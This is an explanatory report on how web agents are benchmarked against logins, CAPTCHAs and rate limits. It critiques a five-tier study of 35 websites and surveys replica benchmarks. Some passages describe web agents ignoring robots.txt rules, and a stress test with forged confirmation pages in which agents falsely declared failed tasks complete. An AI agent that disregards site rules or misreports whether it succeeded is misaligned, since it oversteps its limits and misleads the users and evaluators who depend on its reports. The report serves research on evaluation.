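# Benchmarking web agents on live sites with logins, CAPTCHAs and rate limits

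## Web agents, live sites and the barriers they meet

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a task a user has described in words, such as finding a hotel room or comparing flights. Examples include OpenAI's Operator, Google DeepMind's Project Mariner and Meta's shopping assistant Muse. Some are computer-use agents, which view the screen through screenshots, act with a mouse and keyboard, and can operate any program, not only a browser.

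Researchers measure web agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, by counting how often an agent succeeds. In a live-site benchmark, the tasks run on real public websites. An agent can fail there because it misreads or mishandles the page, or because the site blocks it with a login, a CAPTCHA or a limit on requests. A benchmark that reports only the share of tasks completed doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure. Several groups have tried to separate them, one by sorting 35 websites into five tiers.

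### How a web agent works

An agent works in a loop. Software opens a page in a browser and passes a representation of it to a large language model. The model picks one action, such as clicking a button, typing text, scrolling down or going back. The software carries out the action, the page changes, and the loop repeats until the model gives an answer or the run reaches a limit on steps or time. The representation may be text (the page's HTML code, or the simplified outline that browsers prepare for screen readers) or a screenshot. Early agents used mostly text, while newer ones also use screenshots.

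Some tasks need far more rounds of this loop than others. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) ran Operator on 535 web tasks. Operator took between 29 seconds and almost 23 minutes to finish a task.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of bot, of which web agents are the newest. An HTTP scraper downloads a page's raw code without opening a browser. A browser automation framework, such as Selenium or Playwright, drives a real browser through steps that a programmer scripted in advance. Most web agents add a language model to such a framework, so they can follow plain-language instructions and handle pages that nobody scripted for them. They also run into defences that site operators built to counter scrapers and scripts.

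### Saved pages, replicas and live sites

The simplest way to test an agent is on saved pages. Mind2Web, a benchmark from 2023, has 2,350 tasks across 137 websites. It shows the agent a stored copy of a page and checks whether the agent predicts the right next action. The pages look real, and every agent gets the same ones. But the agent cannot explore the site, so it cannot try a different route that is equally good.

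Replicas are working imitations of websites that researchers host themselves. WebArena, the best-known set, has 812 tasks, and small programs check whether the agent completed each one. Researchers can reset a replica to the same starting state before every run. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious chores such as collecting large amounts of information from many pages, uses WebArena's replicas for this reason. On a live shopping site, the product listings and review counts would change between runs.

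Simulated sites are less realistic than live ones. Akkil and colleagues point out that they offer few page designs and few types of interaction. *WAREX* (2025) adds that benchmarks built on them assume every page loads properly over a stable network. Imitating real sites more closely takes a lot of work. *WebHarbor* (2026) presents 153 replicas of real websites, which AI coding agents built and human volunteers checked. In a pilot with 26 sites, the volunteers found visual defects in 13 and broken or shallow interactions in 14.

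Live sites have everything the imitations leave out, but the people running the test control none of it. Tasks expire as sites change, and *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks had stopped working within a year. WebVoyager, a widely used live-site benchmark, had more than 75 tasks with fixed calendar dates, many of which have since passed. The sports site ESPN may also show or hide whole sports depending on the visitor's location. Grading is harder too, because the right answer can change from week to week. Akkil and colleagues cite a finding that automatic graders disagreed with human ones on 20–40% of WebVoyager results.

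The table below compares the main benchmarks. The last column shows whether the agent has to log in through the page itself. Most of the entries come from *WebHarbor*.

| Benchmark | Setting | Websites | Agent logs in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mind2Web | Saved pages | 137 | No |
| WebArena | Replicas | 6 | Yes |
| REAL | Replicas | 11 | No, it starts logged in |
| WebHarbor | Replicas | 153 | In about a third of tasks |
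| WebVoyager | Live | 15 | No |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live | 136 | No |

The two live-site benchmarks leave out logins. Logins appear only on replica sites, where the researchers hold the accounts and no company's bot detection screens login attempts.

### Page difficulty and access barriers

One task in *Emergence WebVoyager* is to find a hotel in Bali with free WiFi and air conditioning, for four nights starting 20 days after the test. Suppose the agent also has to report the price, and that the booking site is open to everyone. The agent might have to close a cookie banner, type "Bali", choose the right suggestion, click forward through a calendar, tick two filters and scroll through a list that keeps loading. These are all part of page difficulty, which is how hard a page is to read and operate once it is open. Page difficulty includes layout, pop-ups, widgets and the number of steps. It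 can also include things a human visitor doesn't see, such as a page embedded within another or content drawn as graphics outside the normal page structure.

Suppose the same site shows its prices only to members. The calendar and filters are unchanged, but to reach them the agent now needs a password and a code from the member's phone, and it has to tick a box to confirm that it is not a robot. These are access barriers, meaning anything a site uses to control who may proceed. If the agent has no password, or the site flags its browser as suspicious, the test ends at the barrier. This is called a blocked run, and it doesn't show whether the agent can use the calendar.

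The two are not completely separate. A login form is still a form, and an agent can fail a picture puzzle just by clicking in the wrong place. A task's wording can also change which kind of difficulty the agent meets. In one WebVoyager task, agents had to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, which on most sites would mean logging in and paying, but the designers only wanted them to find one. Akkil and colleagues changed the verb to "find".

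### What each barrier checks

A password login checks "something you know", as NIST, the US standards institute, puts it in its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof, usually "something you have", such as a phone that receives a one-time code. Under NIST's rules, a code sent to a separate device works only once and expires within ten minutes. Some sites email the code instead, which NIST does not accept, but an emailed code stops an agent just as well. In a test, somebody has to give the agent the password, and the code goes to a device or inbox outside the page the agent is working on.

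A CAPTCHA is a test, usually a visible puzzle or checkbox, meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Fayolle and colleagues describe how CAPTCHAs changed over two decades, from reading text to sorting images, listening to audio and playing mini-games, as machine learning became able to solve many of the simpler designs.

A non-interactive check evaluates the visit, often without showing a puzzle. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation describes a score for each request, from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a good interaction). Such systems use signals like cursor movements, cookies and browsing history. The site's operator sets a threshold, 0.5 by default, and decides what happens below it. For logins, Google recommends requiring a second factor or email verification when the score is low. In general, it advises sites to act behind the scenes instead of blocking traffic.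 This complicates benchmarking, because an agent with a low score may meet an extra login step or have its comment held for moderation, with no explanation on the page. The check is also hard to reproduce on a replica. Google warns that scores on a test version of a site may differ from those on the real one, because the system learns from real traffic.

Some sites use proof-of-work, which makes the visitor's computer solve a calculation before the page opens. Visiting thousands of pages therefore takes a lot of computation, but the calculation isn't meant to distinguish people from programs.

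Rate limits restrict how many requests a visitor can make in a given period. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the standard refusal, code 429, "Too Many Requests". In its example, a site allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour and tells anyone over the limit to wait 3,600 seconds. Sites choose how to count requests under the standard, and may apply the limit to one page or to a whole group of servers. A site may also drop the connection without sending a 429, which makes a rate limit look much like an outage. NIST also requires sites to cap the number of failed login attempts on each account.

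The last item, robots.txt, is a file in which a site lists the pages that automated visitors should stay away from. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the formal standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that these "are not a form of access authorization". The file does not block visitors that ignore it. Fayolle and colleagues cite studies in which many of the crawlers run by AI companies followed the rules, but web agents often did not.

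### Why sites use barriers, and why some refuse customers' agents

Bots make up between 30% and 50% of web traffic, according to two industry estimates that Fayolle and colleagues cite, and "bad bots" about 14%. Bad bots try stolen passwords on many accounts, commit fraud, post spam and copy content. Even harmless bots use server capacity that the site pays for, and they do not respond to advertising. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, scanned 350,174 landing pages and found at least one of four common bot-detection services on 35,786 of them. About two thirds of those pages used reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle. The 35,786 figure is a lower bound because many sites put such checks only on inner pages like sign-in and checkout.

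Agents that shop for real customers are a newer problem. In *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, Parvez (2026) gives three explanations for why sites block them: security, mistaken identity and deliberate policy.

Banks stress security. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, objected in October 2026 to agents that move money by using shared login details and reading the screen. He called these methods unsafe and said that customers who hand over their details may be liable for what the agent does. Walmart seems to have blocked Meta's Muse by mistake, as its ordinary bot checks stopped Muse even though Walmart is a partner of Meta.

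Other refusals are a matter of policy. eBay's rules forbid unauthorised agents that buy on a user's behalf. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data, according to Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. Neely suspects a commercial motive, since a business may not want an intermediary between itself and its customers. News publishers are also increasingly barring bots. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, links this trend to bot traffic that now rivals human readership.

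Amazon has gone furthest in blocking shopping agents. It has blocked Meta's Muse and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), though some other retailers accept such agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Amazon could not use robots.txt against Muse because the agent had no name of its own to list there, so Amazon relied on its conditions of use, according to Manic's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Amazon is also suing the AI company Perplexity over a similar agent. In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted an order that had kept that agent from buying on Amazon for its users, because the court thought Amazon unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's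 Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court left that ruling in place in September, and the wider dispute continues.

It is often hard to tell from outside which explanation applies. Neely, summarising The Verge, writes that the airline Delta is stopping agents from booking tickets. InternetUA reports only that Delta has no booking integration for outside agents and did not confirm whether it blocks any of them on purpose.

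### One success rate, two kinds of failure

The main result reported for a web agent is usually its success rate, the share of runs that graders judge complete and correct. Early benchmarks tried to keep access barriers from affecting this rate by choosing sites without them. WebVoyager aimed to leave out any site that triggered CAPTCHAs, but Akkil and colleagues say this is getting harder to guarantee, even for common sites like Amazon. *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that anti-bot measures will become more restrictive. Bot detection already blocked about 38% of the tasks when the *WebHarbor* team ran Online-Mind2Web.

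Two agents that each complete 40 out of 100 tasks can fail for different reasons. If bot detection blocks the first agent on 38 tasks, it completes 40 of the 62 tasks it can attempt, or about 65%. If the second agent is never blocked, all 60 of its failures happen on pages it can see and click. The first agent's biggest problem is access, while the second needs to get better at using web pages, but the 40% success rate doesn't show this difference. The rate can also fall from one month to the next without any change in the agent if a few more sites block it.

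## The five-tier test of 35 websites

When a single success rate can't show whether an agent failed because of the pages or the barriers, one remedy is to group the test sites beforehand and report a rate for each group. In *Beyond BeautifulSoup*, Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang (2026) sorted 35 websites into five tiers, from plain public pages to pages with a CAPTCHA, and tested two agents on every tier.

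Web scraping, the automatic collection of data from websites, used to require someone who could write code and handle logins. Bhardwaj and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far a beginner could get with ready-made AI tools, which explains some choices that would look odd in a pure test of agents. Their hypothetical beginner can run a Python script, open accounts and write a request to a chatbot, but has little time or money and doesn't know the finer points of scraping software. They call this a conservative baseline because a skilled user, whether a fraud researcher or a spammer, could do at least as much.

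### Tools and tiers

Two of the four tools, BeautifulSoup and Scrapy, were programming libraries. BeautifulSoup extracts text from a page's HTML. Scrapy also fetches pages, follows links and manages sessions. A chatbot wrote the scripts for both, and the user ran them and asked for corrections. As the researchers used them, neither ran the JavaScript that many modern pages need to load their content.

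The other two tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Simular.ai, were agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an Anthropic model with built-in tools for browsing and extracting data. Simular.ai looks at a real browser window and clicks and types in it. The researchers used each through its ordinary website and gave it instructions in plain language.

| Tier | Definition | Sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple HTML | Public, static pages that need no login or JavaScript | The Hacker News, Wikipedia, Investopedia, Goodreads |
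| Complex HTML | Static pages with a deeper structure, such as nested tables or several columns | CNN, BBC, New York Times, Reuters, National Geographic, NPR, Vimeo |
| Simple authentication | Username and password, without advanced anti-bot measures | PayPal, eBay, edX, Coursera, Figma, YouTube, Netflix, Apple, Spotify, GitHub |
| Complex authentication | A second check as well, in this test an emailed code | Facebook, Reddit, Microsoft, Ticketmaster, Booking.com, Macy's, Bitly, Amazon, Slack, Expedia |
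| CAPTCHA | Demonstration pages that run a CAPTCHA on every visit | reCAPTCHA v2 checkbox, 2Captcha normal, reCAPTCHA v3 scores, 2Captcha v3 Enterprise, Geetest adaptive |

The list has 36 entries, one more than the authors counted. They wanted sites that people commonly scrape, with a range of login methods and ways of building pages.

### How the runs worked

All runs took place on one Mac, over one Wi-Fi connection, within 72 hours. The researchers fixed the tasks and software versions in advance and left random gaps between runs. They cleared the browser session each time so that no tool could benefit from an earlier login. The paper gives the number of runs for each tool and site as three in one passage and "up to three" in another.

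The success rate is the share of runs with complete and correct output. Execution time is the average length of the successful runs, so slow failures don't increase it. The researchers also rated manual effort as low if a run needed at most one retry, medium if it needed two to four retries or some prompt adjustment, and high if it needed five or more retries or substantial debugging.

For each run, the researchers noted whether the tool reached the target page, whether it extracted the right content and whether it saved a usable file. The published results combine these outcomes into one rate. A separate count of the runs that never reached the page would help considerably in distinguishing blocked runs from failures on the page itself. The researchers also noted cases of rate limiting and half-loaded pages, but the paper doesn't give counts of them.

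### Success, time and effort

| Tier | Simular.ai | Claude | BeautifulSoup | Scrapy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple HTML | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Complex HTML | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Simple authentication | 0.63 | 0.20 | Not supported | Not supported |
| Complex authentication | 0.70 | 0.12 | Not supported | Not supported |
| CAPTCHA | 0.10 | 0.05 | Not supported | Not supported |

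Simular succeeded in every HTML run, about two thirds of the login runs and one CAPTCHA run in ten. Claude matched it only on the simple pages. On complex HTML, Claude did worse than a BeautifulSoup script, which fits poorly with the paper's heading that agents excel on complex and protected websites. The paper's conclusion that only agents "consistently succeed" on such sites overstates the results for Simular, which failed about one login in three, and is wrong for Claude, which failed at least four in five.

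On simple HTML, the scripts finished in under two seconds. The agents took 10 to 20 seconds, which the authors put at 15 to 20 times as long, and did the job no better than a good script would have. The authors attribute the delay to operating a browser. They give times for the other tiers only in a chart with a logarithmic scale.

The scripts took medium effort on both HTML tiers. Simular took low effort on HTML, medium on logins and high on CAPTCHAs. Claude took low effort on simple HTML and high effort on logins and CAPTCHAs. Its effort on complex HTML is medium in the effort table but low in the text. According to the abstract, as little as one prompt and fewer than five changes can produce a complete workflow. The authors' own effort ratings are consistent with this for the HTML pages and for Simular on logins, but not for Claude on logins or for either agent on CAPTCHAs.

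### What else changes from tier to tier

The change from one tier to the next in an agent's column shows the effect of the added barrier only if the tiers differ in little else.

The authors rate each tier twice, once for technical complexity and once for authentication and protection. Simple HTML gets the lowest mark on both scales, and complex HTML is rated higher only for complexity. The two login tiers and the CAPTCHA tier are above the lowest mark on both. No agent therefore faced a login on a page rated as simple, so the test can't isolate the effect of a login. In their criteria for choosing sites, the authors list rate limiting, CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare, a service that screens visitors on behalf of websites, under technical complexity, along with the software used to build the pages. If they used the same definition to rate the tiers, the complexity marks partly measure barriers.

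The comparison between the complex HTML and simple authentication tiers comes closest to being fair, since both have raised complexity and only the second has logins. Simular's score drops from 1.00 to 0.63 between them, and Claude's from 0.57 to 0.20. But the tiers also use different sites (CNN in one, PayPal in the other) and different tasks.

According to the method description, every tool extracted items chosen in advance, such as article titles, product prices or profile names. The prompts in the appendix require much less. For both HTML tiers, the agent had to open each site's home page, look for a known keyword or a visible title, and record whether this worked and how long it took. No step involves reading a nested table, so the task barely tests the feature that defines the complex tier. For the login tiers, the agent had to open the login page, enter a username and password, and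 check that its profile name appeared afterwards. An agent that could open pages but not fill in forms would score 1.00 on the HTML tiers and zero on the login tiers, even if no site tried to block it.

The prompts also make it harder to compare Simular with the scripts. If the BeautifulSoup scripts extracted headlines while Simular only confirmed that a page had loaded, their scores of 0.80 and 1.00 on complex HTML are for different tasks.

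The time limits also vary. The prompts tell the agent to give up on a site that fails to load within 20 seconds on the HTML tiers, 50 seconds on logins, 500 seconds on the sample login with an emailed code, and 15 minutes on CAPTCHAs. Longer tasks need longer limits, but the differences make the rates harder to compare. According to a note in the appendix, both login tiers used the same prompt, which has the 50-second limit, while the separate prompt for emailed codes allows ten times as long. If the researchers used the longer limit throughout the complex login tier, that could help explain why Simular did no worse there than with passwords alone. The prompts mention only loading time, so it is also unclear whether an agent would count the seconds it spent typing.

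### Sites that fit more than one tier

Claude's 0.57 on complex HTML could have several causes, so it is hard to tell what the tier measured. With three runs on each of seven sites, 0.57 is 12 successes out of 21. Claude may have failed to understand some home pages, heavy pages may have missed the 20-second limit, or some sites may have blocked it. Six of the seven are news or magazine publishers, which increasingly bar bots. Blocking would produce 12 successes if four sites opened every time and three never did. Many other splits also add up to 12, though, and the paper has no results for individual sites that could settle the question.

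The distinction between the two login tiers is also unclear. The authors put GitHub in the simple tier. According to GitHub's *Verifying new devices when signing in*, a user without two-factor authentication may have to enter an emailed code when signing in from an unrecognised device or after clearing cookies. The authors cleared the session between runs, so some GitHub runs may have needed an emailed code, the defining feature of the complex tier. The prompt for simple logins doesn't direct the agent to an inbox, so those runs would probably fail and lower the simple tier's success rate.

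YouTube is also in the simple tier, and its users sign in with a Google account. According to Google's *Sign in with a supported browser*, the company might block sign-ins from browsers controlled by software. This is an anti-bot measure, although the tier's definition excludes sites with advanced ones. The same policy applies to the complex tier, because the sample prompt there sends the agent to Gmail to collect its login code. One run can therefore involve logins with two companies, and a refusal by Google would count as a failure on Expedia. Simular completed 70% of the runs in this tier, so Google can't have refused it very often, at least if those runs followed the published prompt.

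None of the tiers covers rate limiting, although the authors list it among the protections they looked for when choosing sites. The test could hardly have measured it, since three visits to a site over up to three days are far less traffic than request limits are meant to catch. The five or more retries Claude needed on logins might have triggered a limit, because sites also restrict failed login attempts, but the authors don't report whether any account got locked.

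### Demonstration CAPTCHAs

The test used demonstration pages for CAPTCHAs because they run the same kind of check every time, so each tool gets the same test. A public website may show a CAPTCHA on one visit and not on the next, or show a harder one when the visitor behaves suspiciously, and a researcher can't easily reproduce that.

A drawback of this design is that it doesn't measure how often an agent would meet a CAPTCHA. An agent that passes 10% of the CAPTCHAs it sees would get stuck on 90% of visits to a site that always shows one, but on only 18% of visits to a site that shows one a fifth of the time. Simular's rate of 0.10 is compatible with either situation, and with anything in between.

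The five pages also run different kinds of test. Going by their names, two use reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background without showing them a puzzle. The published prompt covers a reCAPTCHA v2 page, where the agent has to tick a box, submit the form and confirm a success message. The paper doesn't explain what counted as success on a page with no box to tick. Background scores also suit demonstration pages poorly. Google advises that reCAPTCHA works best with plenty of context about how both honest and abusive visitors use a site, and a page that exists only to demonstrate a CAPTCHA has little normal use to learn from.

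Newer CAPTCHA tests on simulated pages also give up some realism for repeatability, but they have far more puzzles than five.

### Who recorded the successes

In all the published prompts, the researchers instruct the agent to record its own result. After each site, it writes "Success" or "Fail" to a file, along with the time taken and the sign it used to check. The researchers also kept screenshots, error logs and output files, so they could have corrected a false entry. They don't report whether they did so or which record they used for the success table.

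Agents often misjudge whether they have succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to trip agents up. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in 99–100% of the altered runs, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to Amazon, received a forged message that it had gone through, and stopped without checking the order. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on ten purpose-built websites, avoids this problem by using a script to compare the page with its expected state after every action, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own verdict.

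The failure rates from sites with deliberate traps don't apply to a login on Netflix, but they do show that if Bhardwaj and colleagues relied on the agents' files, any error probably made the published success rates too high. Claude's login success rates of 0.20 and 0.12 show that it didn't claim success everywhere.

### Counting the runs

Seven of the 14 measured rates published in the table are impossible if each tool made exactly three pass-or-fail runs on every listed site. For example, the four simple HTML sites would give 12 runs per tool, so the highest possible rates below 1.00 would be 0.92 (11/12) and 0.83 (10/12), but the table lists 0.93 and 0.82.

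Most of the misfits could be explained if the researchers sometimes made fewer than three runs. Scrapy's 0.82, for example, would be 9 out of 11. Fewer runs can't explain two of the rates. BeautifulSoup's 0.93 on simple HTML requires at least 14 runs, and there were at most 12. Claude's 0.05 on CAPTCHAs requires at least 19, but five pages with three runs each give only 15, and one success in 15 would be 0.07. The researchers may have counted retries as extra attempts, which would also explain how a tool limited to three runs could need "5+ retries". They may also have given partial credit, although their definition of success doesn't allow it. The number of runs behind each rate is therefore uncertain, and the calculations below assume three per site.

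### How much chance could explain

With so few runs, luck alone can change a success rate substantially. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every benchmark score. For pass-or-fail results, it is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the success rate and n the number of runs, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. The formula works well for large tests, but for one success in 15 runs it gives an interval from −6% to 19%, even though a success rate can't be negative. For a perfect score, it gives no uncertainty. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), a result about averages of many observations, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points.

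The Wilson interval behaves better in small samples. Its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For Simular's simple logins, p is 19/30 and n is 30. The middle of the interval comes out at 0.62, a little closer to one half than the observed 0.63, and the interval reaches 0.16 to either side, from about 46% to 78%. The same calculation for other rates gives the following.

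| Agent and tier | Published rate | Successes, at three runs per site | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simular.ai, complex HTML | 1.00 | 21 of 21 | 85–100% |
| Simular.ai, simple authentication | 0.63 | 19 of 30 | 46–78% |
| Simular.ai, complex authentication | 0.70 | 21 of 30 | 52–83% |
| Claude, complex HTML | 0.57 | 12 of 21 | 37–76% |
| Claude, simple authentication | 0.20 | 6 of 30 | 10–37% |

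Simular did slightly better on the logins that were supposed to be harder. The difference between the two rates is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12 points, so a gap this large in either direction would be common even if the two tiers were equally hard. The longer time limit and the GitHub codes may have played a part, but the data can't show whether they did.

For CAPTCHAs, one success in 15 runs gives an interval of about 1% to 30%, and two successes give about 4% to 38%. Neither count exactly matches the published 0.05 and 0.10, but the intervals are too wide to rank the two agents on this tier.

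### Three runs on one site

These intervals are all too narrow because they treat each run as independent. A site that blocks an agent on Monday will probably block it on Tuesday. Miller makes the same point about language models that answer one question several times. If the results within a group always agree, the group contains no more information than a single result. On three existing benchmarks with related questions, accounting for such groups made the standard error between 1.1 and 3 times as large. With three runs per site, the standard error can become at most √3, or about 1.7, times as large.

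In the extreme case where all three runs on a site always end the same way, each login tier effectively has ten results instead of 30. Six successes out of ten give an interval of 31–83%, and seven give 40–89%. Simular's runs on the simple logins can't have been quite that consistent, because its 19 successes are not a multiple of three, so it must have logged in to at least one site on some runs but not others. The true uncertainty probably lies between the two calculations.

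Results on different sites may not be independent either. The HTML and password prompts list several websites for the agent to visit one after another, so a problem in one session could have spoiled several results. Trouble with a Gmail account could have done the same in the complex tier. No interval accounts for how the sites were chosen. Bhardwaj and colleagues picked well-known sites by hand, and ten well-known sites with a login are not a random sample of all such sites.

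### The scripts behind a login

Six cells of the success table are marked "Not supported", which is not the same as a score of zero. The authors explain the label as a task that a tool couldn't complete with the basic prompts in their test. Under the effort table, they define it slightly differently, as a scenario that nobody could reasonably automate with the tool without great effort or expert help. They don't report how many attempts, if any, the label is based on. Scrapy can handle logins, as the authors mention in describing it, but the label means that the beginner in their scenario wouldn't get that far.

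The researchers left out browser automation frameworks such as Selenium, on the grounds that beginners struggle to set them up. That is reasonable for a study of beginners, but it means that the agents had browsers and the scripts didn't. A script without a browser would fail on a login page that depends on JavaScript, however skilled its author. The gap between agents and scripts on pages behind a login therefore comes partly from the browser and partly from the language model, in unknown proportions.

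### Conclusions that survive

Across both login tiers, Simular succeeded in about 67% of runs and Claude in about 16%. The difference holds up even if each of the 20 sites counts only once, which comes to roughly 13 sites for Simular and 3 for Claude, with intervals of 43–82% and 5–36%. Both agents had the same prompts and sites, so the flaws in the tiers affect them alike. The comparison doesn't show why Simular did better. It may have handled forms better, or sites may have flagged its browser as suspicious less often.

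It also seems safe to conclude that scripts are much faster than agents on simple static pages, since most of these problems couldn't explain a gap of 15 to 20 times. Simular's 40 or so successful logins show that an agent on sale to the public could sign in to large commercial websites when a user gave it a password, and sometimes when it also had to fetch a code. Both agents did badly on the demonstration CAPTCHAs, though how badly is uncertain.

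The study can't be used to estimate how much a login, a code or a CAPTCHA hinders an agent, because the page, the task and the time limit all change along with the barrier. Researchers would have to put the same page behind different defences and keep everything else fixed.

The authors say the test was limited by its use of a single computer, fixed tool versions and a small number of websites. They suggest using a larger and more varied set of sites, including more with strong bot defences.

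The fixed model versions matter most to anyone using the results today. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives October 28, 2025 as the retirement date for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three months before Bhardwaj and colleagues presented their results at the AAAI conference in Singapore. Requests to retired models fail on Anthropic's own platforms, so nobody can repeat the Claude half of the test there. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, and its newest models date from November 2026. The websites have also changed. For example, Amazon, one of the ten sites in the complex login tier, now blocks Meta's shopping agent.

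## Page difficulty measured without access barriers

The complex HTML tier in the five-tier test barely tested complex pages. Other researchers have given agents real work on hard pages without logins or bot defences. Some build the pages themselves, and others use live sites that are open to everyone.

### Replicas and small games

In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built working copies of 11 popular sites, including Amazon, Gmail, Uber and United Airlines. Agents start logged in, and the researchers deliberately left out CAPTCHAs. Prices, dates and stock never change, so every agent gets the same pages. In their 2025 test, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07% of the 112 tasks. People with three minutes per task completed 96.42%.

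No site blocked these agents, so they failed for other reasons. On the Amazon copy, one agent had to put two items in the cart, pressed the wrong button for the second, and checked out with only the first. On the Uber copy, agents opened the menu for scheduling a later ride and couldn't find their way back.

WebGames is a set of small browser challenges that run without any outside website. In February 2025, the best system solved 41.2% of them, compared with 95.7% for people. A later version of *WebGames* reported 48% for the best system. By November 2025, the agent in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) had solved 45 of the 53 challenges, or about 85%. Five of the eight it missed, such as copying a picture pixel by pixel, needed very precise vision.

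Progress on REAL is harder to follow. AGI, Inc.'s *What is REAL Bench?* gives a score of about 45% for Agent-0, the company's own agent. It also reports 99.8% for a newer product, AGI-0, but that score comes from 1,000 shopping tasks on a REAL replica, not the benchmark's 112 tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that REAL's tasks are fixed scenarios that don't systematically vary the site's appearance or starting data, so a high score could partly reflect familiarity with those scenarios.

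*WebArena-Pro* (November 2026), a reproducible benchmark, gives a better idea of how hard the pages are for current models. GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 share the top score of 62.3%, with a limit of 50 steps per task. GPT 6.1 Sol completed 81.8% of the communication tasks, but no agent scored above 57.1% in business operations.

These scores cover whole tasks. *Back to Basics* (2026) notes that most web benchmarks measure how far an agent gets but don't trace its failures to particular skills.

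### Seven dimensions of difficulty

WebForge-Bench, from April 2026, has 934 tasks, each on its own small generated website, and rates every task on seven kinds of difficulty. The tasks span three overall difficulty levels and seven domains: consumer transactions, content moderation, business processes, information retrieval, platform management, tool use and content creation.

*WebForge* aims to solve what it calls the "benchmark trilemma". By its account, no earlier benchmark was realistic, reproducible and easy to scale up at the same time. Replica sites lacked the pop-ups and delays of the real web, and one earlier benchmark needed about 3,000 hours of human work for 175 tasks.

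WebForge uses four AI agents to create and test tasks on websites it builds. The first plans a task and sets its seven difficulty levels. The second builds the website, modelling its design on real sites and filling it with real data. The third repairs dead links and adds cookie banners, pop-up adverts and slow loading. The fourth opens the site in a browser and tries to carry out the planned solution within 50 actions. Of 1,260 planned tasks, 934 passed this last check.

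In one task, the user wants to book a wedding venue for 80 guests in May 2026. The agent has to find affordable dates on a colour-coded calendar, check a chart on another page for when the white roses bloom, and pick a Saturday if possible. Only 16 May fits. The venue costs $3,200 and the catering $90 a guest, which makes $10,400, and a 10% service fee brings the total to $11,440. The agent must report this total and a confirmation code. The site also issues codes for wrong bookings, and these look just like the correct code.

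The table shows how the planner sets each level, with the wedding task's levels in the last column.

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Wedding task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jump depth (page changes in the whole task) | Fewer than 3 | 3–5 | 6 or more | 3 |
| Jump breadth (options to weigh on one page) | Fewer than 3 | 3–5 | 6 or more | 2 |
| Page interaction (actions on one page) | Clicks or a single field | 3–5, such as a form with several fields | 6 or more, such as a multi-step form | 2 |
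| Visual complexity | Text is enough | One simple chart or image | For example, two charts to compare | 3 |
| Information complexity | Key facts are prominent | Some scanning needed | Facts buried in long or cluttered pages | 2 |
| Reasoning and calculation | Direct lookup | Simple sums or comparisons | Several steps of reasoning, or complex maths | 3 |
| Risk | Low | Irreversible step with a clear confirmation | Irreversible step with no obvious warning | 2 |

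The first five dimensions describe the pages and how the agent has to use them. Reasoning and risk depend more on the task. Working out the price of the wedding, for example, would take the same arithmetic on paper.

A task's levels on the seven dimensions determine its overall level. A task is at level 1 overall if no dimension is at level 3 and at most two are at level 2. Level 2 requires at least two dimensions at level 2 and at most one at level 3. Level 3 requires at least two dimensions at level 3 and at least two others at level 2.

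### Scores by level and dimension

Across 14 model set-ups, the average success rate was 73.9% at level 1, 54.8% at level 2 and 28.1% at level 3. Success varied much less by domain, with averages between 48.3% and 57.2%. The next table compares the easiest and hardest tasks on each dimension for three models.

| Success rate, level 1 → level 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 Nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
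| Overall level | 86.4% → 58.0% | 85.7% → 48.1% | 61.8% → 6.1% |
| Jump depth | 86.5% → 60.2% | 85.8% → 50.0% | 61.8% → 5.6% |
| Jump breadth | 84.8% → 51.2% | 85.9% → 48.1% | 59.2% → 7.4% |
| Page interaction | 84.0% → 65.0% | 81.7% → 49.0% | 61.5% → 3.0% |
| Visual complexity | 90.8% → 55.8% | 86.5% → 51.5% | 50.1% → 12.6% |
| Information complexity | 84.7% → 53.2% | 81.2% → 48.9% | 47.2% → 9.9% |
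| Reasoning and calculation | 91.4% → 58.3% | 87.4% → 46.8% | 51.2% → 6.4% |
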